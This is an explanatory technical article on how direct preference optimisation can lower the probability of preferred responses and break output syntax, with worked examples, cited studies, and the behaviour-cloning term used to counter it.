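# Why direct preference optimisation can break output format and syntax, and what a behaviour-cloning term does about it

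## Preference training, supervised training and well-formed output

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person, another model or a checking program has judged better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs no reward model and generates no text during training, which made it popular with developers of open models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Lambert lists two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, as recent examples of its use, and judges that DPO produces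 a solid model but not the best one.

During DPO, a model that used to write valid code or reliably close its tags can stop doing so, even as the training loss keeps improving. This matters most when a program has to read the output. A common countermeasure is to add a supervised loss on the better answer to the DPO loss. Researchers call this added loss a behaviour-cloning term, among other names.

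### How a language model scores a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or symbols such as a bracket or a line break. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a response, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks an end-of-sequence token. Stopping at the right place therefore depends on the probability of that token.

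The same model can score a response that already exists. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *POVQA* (2025), a paper on answering questions about video, has the standard expansion:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here π is the model, x is the prompt, y is the response, y_i is its i-th token and y_{<i} is all the tokens before that one. Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its probability is their product, 0.36, and its log-probability is −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.69 = −1.02. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, a response of 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a log-probability of about −21,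 which is a probability of less than one in a billion.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a change in the total does not show which tokens changed. The total falls by 2.3 if one token's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.10, and by the same amount if each of 200 tokens loses a little over 1% of its probability. The model writes almost as before when the drop is spread over 200 tokens. When the drop is all on one token, the model will usually write something else there, which breaks the code if that token was a closing bracket.

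### Supervised fine-tuning

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this by training the model to reproduce given responses token by token. Its loss is the average negative log-probability of those responses:

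$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, 𝒟 for the dataset, and 𝔼 for the average over it. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but excludes the prompt's tokens. Since the response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, every token contributes to the loss, including commas and closing tags.

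A model learns much of its ability to produce well-formed output during supervised training. Lambert describes training the one-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 on a dataset of human-written answers. Before this training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers that separate the user's turn from its own. After a few hundred steps, it answers concisely and stops.

However, SFT has no negative examples. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70b-chat on correct solutions to grade-school maths problems and tracked the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions. Both rose, and the log-probability of incorrect solutions stayed just below that of correct ones. This is plausible because two attempts at the same problem share much of their wording and all of their layout.

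### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser). For code, a program can often judge the responses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, studied models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They sampled several queries per question, ran each one, and counted it as correct if it returned the same records as the dataset's own answer. In each pair, the chosen response was a correct query and the rejected response was an incorrect one.

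The DPO loss depends on one quantity per pair, the margin m. It is the change in the log-probability of the chosen response since a fixed starting point, called the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected response:

$$m = \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\right] - \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

The loss is minus the log of the sigmoid of beta times the margin, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset:

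$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \sigma(\beta m)\right]$$

The symbols in the two formulas are:

- π_θ is the model in training.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually the one from which DPO starts.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- β (beta) is a positive constant that the developer sets. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

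When training starts from the reference model, the margin is initially zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, a margin of 20 lowers the loss to 0.13, and a margin of −20 raises it to 2.13.

The formula comes from RLHF, which maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. The exact solution is the reference model's probability for each response multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability of preferring one item to another as the sigmoid of the difference between their scores.

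KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average is over responses sampled from the trained model. The divergence is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour text that the reference model would rarely produce. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily.

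The derivation also yields the implicit reward of a response, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The full expression for the reward has another term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. So β times the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The name can mislead, because a high implicit reward means that the trained model is more likely than the reference model to write the response. It involves no outside check on the response's quality.

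### Why SFT usually comes first

Developers normally run SFT, then collect or sample preference pairs, then run DPO with the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference. Liu and colleagues followed this order and sampled their queries from the SFT model.

The SFT stage was originally meant to reduce distribution shift, the mismatch between the text in the preference pairs and the text that the reference model would itself produce. In the standard DPO recipe, both responses in a pair come from the reference model. Public preference datasets usually come from some particular SFT model, so Rafailov and colleagues used that model as the reference where they could get it. Where they could not, they made a stand-in by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. For a set of 170,000 dialogues whose answers came from an unknown model, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small pretrained model, on the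 chosen answers before any DPO. They did not give valid syntax as a reason for SFT, although a model does retain formatting patterns learned during that stage.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" showed that preference training could ruin a model's text. One of its baselines, unlikelihood training, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with no reference model and no sigmoid. On summarisation prompts, it produced strings in which the word "when" repeats dozens of times. The paper attributed this to the unconstrained lowering of likelihood. In DPO, the sigmoid weakens the push on a pair as its margin grows, and the paper's experiments suggested that this weighting was important for avoiding such collapse. Raising the likelihood of the chosen response was evidently not enough to counter an unlimited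 downward push on the rejected one.

### SFT beforehand and a supervised term during DPO

"SFT" has two easily confused uses in this literature. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use it for the training stage before DPO, but also write "SFT loss" for a loss term they tried adding to DPO.

The SFT stage ends before DPO begins. It determines the starting parameters and, through them, the reference model, but DPO updates don't include the supervised loss. The reference model's log-probabilities remain in the DPO formula as constants. If the chosen response starts to lose probability during DPO, there is no supervised loss term to raise it again.

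A behaviour-cloning term is the supervised loss on the chosen response, added to the DPO loss with a weight α and recomputed at every step. The name comes from robotics and control, where "behaviour cloning" means learning by imitating recorded actions. Other papers call the term an NLL (negative log-likelihood) term or a BC regulariser. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses it to train chatbots, and notes that setting α to zero leaves plain DPO.

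Pang and colleagues ran the comparison that separates the two. They trained Llama-2-70b-chat on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions, with and without the term, and with and without prior SFT on the chosen solutions. These are the shares of test problems that each model solved after one round:

| Starting model | DPO alone | DPO with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 61.8% | 73.1% |
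| The same model after SFT on the chosen solutions | 60.3% | 73.1% |

Running SFT first did not replace the supervised term, and it gave no further gain when the term was included. SFT on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2%, so plain DPO afterwards seems to have lowered that model's accuracy. This result covers one model on one kind of problem, and the score counts only right answers, so it does not establish how the term affects syntax. It does show that prior SFT is not enough reason to leave a supervised term out of a DPO run.

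### What counts as well-formed

Output is well-formed if it passes a mechanical check of its form. Which check applies depends on the task:

- **Python that parses.** The interpreter can break the text down into valid statements. The line `print(total` fails, because its bracket never closes. A perfectly good program also fails if the model puts a sentence of English in front of it and the whole reply goes to the interpreter.
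- **SQL that executes.** The database runs the query without an error. This is stricter than parsing, since a grammatical query still fails if it names a column that does not exist.
- **JSON that validates.** JSON is a text format for structured data. A validator checks the braces, quotation marks and commas. If the developer supplies a schema, it also checks that the required fields are there and hold the right kinds of value.
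- **A reasoning block that closes.** Many models write out their working between an opening and a closing tag before they answer. *ChainPrune* (2026), a paper on shortening such working, prints a training pair in which the chosen response to an equation problem begins with an opening "think" tag. If a model never writes the closing tag, the software that strips out the working finds no answer after it.

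None of these checks tests whether the output is correct. A Python function called `add` that returns `a - b` parses and runs. Conversely, a query with the right tables and conditions is useless if it lacks one quotation mark. An accuracy score counts both kinds of failure as errors, so anyone studying format has to count malformed outputs separately. Liu and colleagues did this for their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model. Before DPO, it got more than 40% of the questions wrong, but only 2.0% of its queries failed to run, so nearly all its mistakes were well-formed.

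The result of the SQL experiment is hard to explain at first sight, because every chosen query in the training pairs had run successfully and returned the right records. DPO is supposed to make such queries more likely relative to the incorrect ones, and it tends to widen that margin. The margin kept growing in all four of the maths runs by Pang and colleagues, although the chosen solutions themselves became less likely in the two runs without the supervised term. In the SQL experiment, the implicit reward of the model's own outputs kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, and the share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%.

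## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on how far apart the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair have moved, not on where either ends up. Suppose training takes the chosen response from a log-probability of −20 to −26 and the rejected one from −22 to −60. The chosen response has lost 6 and the rejected one 38, so the margin is −6 − (−38) = 32. With beta at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.040, even though the model is now about 400 times less likely to write the chosen response (e^6 ≈ 403).

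### One loss, many levels of probability

Adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves the margin unchanged, and therefore the loss too. All four outcomes below start from −20 and −22, with beta at 0.1:

| Chosen response ends at | Rejected response ends at | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | −48 | 6 + 26 = 32 | 0.040 |
| −20 | −54 | 0 + 32 = 32 | 0.040 |
| −26 | −60 | −6 + 38 = 32 | 0.040 |
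| −100 | −134 | −80 + 112 = 32 | 0.040 |

A developer who watches only the DPO loss can't tell whether the preferred response became more likely, or became less likely while the rejected response's probability fell even faster. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, but it can fall without limit.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. They also point to the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the change that the loss makes to the model's parameters:

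$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The factor βσ(−βm) scales the gradient for each pair. With β at 0.1, it is 0.05 at a margin of zero and about 0.004 at a margin of 32. It has the same value in every row of the table, so a chosen response that has fallen to −100 gets no extra weight. Guo and colleagues argue that both log-probabilities tend to drop as the model forgets some of its earlier training, and that nothing in the loss restores them once the margin is wide.

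*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns. In its example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. Beta is 1, and the loss treats the label as correct with probability 10/11 rather than 1, so the best margin is finite. The loss is then lowest whenever the chosen response is exactly 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02, both higher than in the reference model, meet that condition, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005, which are both lower.

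### Labels that always point one way

When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss has a finite best margin. If a fraction p of the labels favour y_w, the average loss is lowest where σ(βm) = p, which gives:

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With beta at 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 14 if 80% of labels favour y_w, and about 46 if 99% do. If all of them do, widening the margin always lowers the loss further.

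Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always beats another, the optimal policy gives the loser zero probability, however strong the KL penalty from which DPO derives. ("Policy" is this literature's term for a model's probabilities over responses.) This happens because the Bradley-Terry model requires the winner to have an infinitely higher reward. Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. Even if only 80% of people would prefer one response, three annotators will all pick it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. When a program judges code by running it, the verdict is normally the same every time, so collecting more labels would not help.

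Beta does not prevent this. It can limit how quickly training approaches the degenerate solution, but Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that it cannot change which solution training approaches. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, trace the behaviour to the logistic function inside the loss. In ordinary classifiers, too, training with the logistic loss keeps making predictions more extreme when the model can separate the two classes perfectly. In practice, developers stop training after a set number of steps, so the margin stays finite, but its size depends on when they stop.

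The two responses also differ in how much they can contribute to the margin. A chosen response that starts at a log-probability of −20 can add at most 20, by becoming almost certain. With beta at 0.1 and the rejected response unchanged, that lowers the loss only to 0.127. The rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit, so it alone can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss was lowest where the rejected response's probability approached zero, regardless of the chosen response's probability.

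Fisch and colleagues proved a general version for the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. In the limit, a policy minimises the loss if and only if every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has a probability above zero, even if it is only one in a trillion. The remaining probability can go to responses that appear in no training pair.

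### Probability on responses outside the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used this freedom to compare DPO with RLHF. For the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO works online, so the model writes responses during training and the reward model scores them. They show in Theorem 4.1 that every policy PPO can find this way also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some policies that minimise the DPO loss.

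The proof that DPO's solutions include all of PPO's has two steps:

1. Every policy has an implicit reward, and the DPO loss of the policy equals the reward model's training loss for that reward. The formula for the optimal policy also turns any reward into a policy. The lowest achievable value is therefore the same for both losses.
2. PPO's solution is the optimal policy for a reward that minimises the reward model's loss. Its DPO loss is equal to that minimum, so it minimises the DPO loss too.

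A single example then shows that DPO has extra solutions. There are three possible responses, and the dataset contains one pair, in which y₁ beats y₂:

| | y₁ (chosen) | y₂ (rejected) | y₃ (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model gives the preferred response y₁ and the rejected response y₂ equal probability, so the reference terms cancel. If a is the trained probability of y₁ and b that of y₂, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A model that gives y₁ probability 0.1, y₂ zero and y₃ 0.9 therefore has zero loss, even though the probability of y₁ has dropped from 0.5 and nobody judged y₃.

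The KL penalty in PPO rules this policy out because it averages over responses the model itself would write. A policy that writes y₃ with probability 0.9 contributes a term of 0.9 × log(0.9/0), which is infinite, so no finite reward can compensate. The formula for the optimal policy also gives y₃ probability zero, because it multiplies the reference probability of zero by a finite number, e^(reward/β). DPO has the same β and the same reference model, but it compares the policy with the reference only on the responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues found, in their analysis and experiments, that this regularisation generally differs from a KL penalty.

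However, the example depends on the reference model giving y₃ a probability of exactly zero, and a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however small. Suppose the reference model gives y₃ a probability of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. The reward model has learned nothing about y₃ from the data. If it scores y₃ the same as y₁, and y₂ far lower, the optimal RLHF policy writes y₃ about 2% of the time. If it scores y₃ higher than y₁ by about 6β, the optimal policy is again 0.1 for y₁ and 0.9 for y₃. The KL penalty thus discourages the bad policy, but preventing it also requires a reward model that scores unfamiliar responses sensibly.

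Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can also overrate such responses. RLHF may still be safer because, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue, reward models in practice underfit one-sided labels, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty keeps its effect. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

The DPO loss leaves probabilities undetermined because the preference pairs cover only some of the possible responses. Probabilities over all responses sum to one, so if comparisons linked every possible response and fixed the ratios between them, they would also fix each probability. Guo and colleagues make a related point by splitting the DPO loss into a part that follows the labels and a part that keeps the model near the reference. Averaged over all possible responses, the second part is zero only if the model and the reference are identical. Standard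 DPO estimates this part from the labelled pairs alone, so the probabilities are again underdetermined.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. Each prompt had one best response, and the preference dataset they generated covered only some of the pairs. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks. After DPO, the probability of one response that the dataset did not cover rose from 0.11 in the reference model to 0.23. The reward model also gave some uncovered responses too high a reward, but PPO still gave them low probability and learned the best response for each prompt. The probability of 0.23 is much lower than the 0.9 in the three-response example, but it came from actual training.

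### Which solutions training reaches

Theorem 4.1 describes policies that the loss permits. Training takes small steps downhill from the reference model, and it need not arrive at the worst of them. A simple case shows how much this matters. Let the model have a separate adjustable score s for each whole response to each prompt, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

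The denominator is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the margin:

$$m = (s_w - s_l) - (s_w^{\text{ref}} - s_l^{\text{ref}})$$

The loss therefore depends on only two adjustable scores. A gradient step raises s_w by some amount δ, lowers s_l by the same δ, and leaves every other score alone. The new probability of the chosen response is:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w) = \frac{e^{\delta}e^{s_w}}{e^{\delta}e^{s_w} + e^{-\delta}e^{s_l} + \sum_{k \neq w,l} e^{s_k}}$$

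The numerator grows by a factor of e^δ. The denominator grows by a smaller factor, because its other terms shrink or stay the same. The chosen response's probability must therefore rise, whatever the size of the step.

If each response had its own score, training would not reach the bad policy in the three-response example. The probabilities start at 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Once training has raised the score of y₁ by 3 and lowered that of y₂ by 3, y₁ has a probability of 99.7% and y₃ has fallen to 0.1%. DPO ends up close to PPO's solution, even though a much worse solution would also have a low DPO loss.

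The guarantee applies only to a step on a single pair. If a prompt has several pairs, a chosen response can still lose probability to another chosen response that is gaining faster. Uncovered responses can also gain probability for a while if the rejected response starts out more likely than the chosen one and loses more probability than the chosen one gains. The rise from 0.11 to 0.23 is therefore weaker evidence of a serious failure than a fall in the chosen response's probability would be.

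*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to dispute the three-response example. In their analysis, each update to a response's probability is proportional to its current probability, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero. This is correct for their model and does not contradict Theorem 4.1, which concerns the minimisers of the loss, not the path to them. In a larger toy test with 20 prompts and 20 responses, they hid up to 40% of the prompt-response combinations from training and saw no obvious shift towards the hidden responses. They suggest that the problem is specific to extreme cases in which one response is best and all others count as equally bad. The preferences in their test were graded, with responses closer to the best one more likely to win.

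Ma and colleagues assume that scores in a large model are nearly separate, partly because two random directions in a very high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. This argument fits preference pairs poorly, because two SQL queries that answer the same question may share nearly all their tokens, and the model computes both scores with the same parameters.

Fisch and colleagues analysed a case with shared parameters, a "bag-of-words" model that gives each token a single weight and ignores word order. For example, such a model might have a vocabulary of four tokens, `(`, `)`, `x` and `y`, and produce responses of exactly three tokens. The chosen response is `(x)` and the rejected one is `(y)`. All weights start at zero, so each of the 64 possible responses has a probability of 1.6%. The brackets occur equally often in both responses and cancel from the margin, so training raises the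 weight of `x`, lowers that of `y`, and leaves the bracket weights at zero.

When the weight of `x` reaches 1, the probability of the chosen response has risen slightly, to 2.1%. When the weight reaches 3, that probability has fallen to 0.19%, and the model writes `xxx` 75% of the time. The loss falls throughout. Raising the weight makes `x` more likely in every position, including those where the chosen response needs a bracket. Fisch and colleagues proved that in such a model DPO shifts probability from the chosen response towards repetitions of the token whose count in the chosen response most exceeds its count in the rejected one. A real language model takes context into account and can learn to write `x` only between brackets, so the example proves that shared parameters can cause the failure, but doesn't show how often they do.

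Real models do show the fall. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of a public preference dataset for 100 passes, far longer than usual, to make the trend easy to see. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, the rejected one faster, so responses outside the pairs must have gained probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both can also fall in Pythia-410M, another small model, while the separation between them improves. If each response had its own separate score and each prompt had only one pair, the chosen response could not have lost probability, so the fall must come from the parameters that responses share and the way their gradients overlap.

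## Why the preferred answer loses probability

The model uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely also changes the probability of the chosen one.

### The overlap condition

Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l the same for the rejected response. In this notation, the DPO gradient for a single pair is −βσ(−βm)(g_w − g_l), so one training step with learning rate η moves the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C = ηβσ(−βm) is a positive number. For a small step, any log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the step. (An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. It is large and positive when the two lists point in similar directions.)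 This gives:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

To first order, then, the chosen response rises only if the squared length of its gradient exceeds the inner product of the two gradients. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived this condition and named the coupling "gradient entanglement". The margin grows in every case, because its change is C‖g_w − g_l‖², which cannot be negative. There are three possible outcomes:

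| Inner product of the gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than ‖g_w‖² but smaller than ‖g_l‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than ‖g_l‖² but smaller than ‖g_w‖² | Rises | Rises less |

The chosen response loses probability when the cosine of the angle between the chosen and rejected gradients exceeds the ratio of their lengths, ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. If the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one, any cosine above 0.5 is enough. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer. One would expect this because a token with probability p contributes a gradient that scales roughly with 1 − p, so unlikely tokens contribute much more than tokens the model is sure of. DPO makes the rejected response less likely, so its gradient tends to lengthen during training.

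During DPO training of Mistral 7B on a summarisation dataset, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose and fell together from step to step, and both trended downward.

### A three-token example

The last layer of a language model shows how such an overlap arises. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a vector called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

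Suppose there are only three tokens and the hidden state has two coordinates, starting at (0.69, 1.39). The scores are then 2.08, 1.39 and 2.08, which give the probabilities in the third column:

| Token | Output vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 1) | 0.400 | 0.117 |
| Rejected | (0, 1) | 0.200 | 0.021 |
| Third | (3, 0) | 0.400 | 0.862 |

The margin depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, so DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between their output vectors, (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). Moving one unit in that direction adds 1 to the chosen token's score, 0 to the rejected token's and 3 to the third token's. The last column shows the result. The chosen token was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now 5.4 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the third token, which appears in neither response,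 now has most of the probability.

A token gains probability only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise over all tokens. Here that average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6 at the start, so the chosen token, whose score rises by only 1, loses probability. The overlap condition gives the same answer. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is (−0.6, 0.4) for the chosen token and (−1.6, 0.4) for the rejected one. The squared length of the chosen gradient is 0.52, less than the two gradients' inner product of 1.12, so the chosen token's probability falls. A move that also raised the second coordinate could reach the same ratio and keep the chosen token likely, but the DPO loss would be no lower.

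The example moves only the hidden state. If training moved only the output vectors, each token would have its own separate score, and the chosen token would have to gain probability. Yuan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for one-token responses and a frozen hidden state. Real training moves both, and in this example the chosen token's probability would rise at first if both trained at the same rate. In a real model, the hidden state depends on the parameters of every earlier layer, so finding out which effect is larger takes an experiment.

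### Likelihood displacement in real models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They coined the usual term for the fall, "likelihood displacement", and defined it for a whole dataset. It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower after training than before, even though the loss has fallen. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

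Their simplest test used a single prompt. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one token to show whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten prompts. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over the ten runs:

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
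|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

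These falls cannot be explained by conflict between prompts or between token positions, because there was only one prompt and each response was one token long. The SFT stage did not cause them either, since base models that skipped it showed similar falls. The labels "benign" and "catastrophic" refer to meaning, so a benign shift can still cause errors in software. A human reader is not affected by a shift from "Yes" to "yes" with a space in front, but a program that expects the exact string may reject it.

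Their explanation is the geometry of the output vectors, or "unembeddings". Writing W for a token's output vector, they proved that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster, other things being equal, the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{w}, W_{l}\rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z, W_{w} - W_{l}\rangle$$

The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. In the three-token example, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

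The same direction determines which tokens gain the most probability. Output vectors partly encode meaning, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" removes much of the meaning they share. The remainder may be only weakly related to "No", which would explain how training a model to prefer "No" can make it write "Yes". The proof treats hidden states as freely adjustable parameters and describes the rate of change at one moment rather than the outcome of a whole run.

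### CHES, a similarity score for longer responses

For responses of several tokens, the hidden states at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

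This has the same form as the overlap condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. It takes much less compute, because it needs one pass of the model over the data and no training. The exact expression multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2, but CHES approximates it by replacing all the coefficients with 1, since most of them were positive. A higher score should still mean a larger fall, but the approximation means that a score of zero is not an exact boundary between rising and falling.

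To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, by CHES score. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO separately on each. The higher the group's CHES score, the more the chosen responses' log-probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Groups ranked by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, showed no such pattern.

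The CHES score partly reflects length. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden states in Llama-3-8B were positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. For this reason, the score was divided by length when it was later used to filter training data.

The researchers also trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The models wrote both responses in each pair, and for over 70% of the prompts both were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another had moved probability away from refusals in general. The researchers do not claim that this always happens, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully.

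### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

Two attempts at the same program can be identical apart from a few tokens. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues observed that DPO lowered the probability of chosen responses in datasets of such pairs, and proposed a variant, DPOP, that penalises the drop. Yuan and colleagues adopted the main assumption from *Smaug* and worked out how the probability changes at each token position.

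Suppose the chosen and rejected functions are identical except for one token. The chosen function contains `price * count`, and the rejected one contains `price + count`.

- Before the operator, both responses have the same tokens in the same context. Their log-probabilities are equal, so they cancel from the margin, and DPO does not push on them directly. They can still shift when other updates change the shared parameters.
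- At the operator, the context is the same but the tokens differ. DPO raises the score of `*` and lowers that of `+`, so `*` becomes more likely.
- After the operator, the tokens are the same again, but the contexts are not, because one contains `*` and the other `+`. These log-probabilities do not cancel. DPO pushes up the probability of `count` after `price *` and pushes down the probability of the same token after `price +`.

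The contexts after the operator are so similar that the two pushes act on nearly the same parameters. *Smaug* assumes that the model gives the later tokens at least as much probability after the correct operator as after the wrong one. Suppose it gives `count` a probability of 0.95 after `*` and 0.90 after `+`. The upward push is proportional to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the downward push to 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. If both act on the same scores, the downward push is larger, so `count` becomes less likely even in the correct program.

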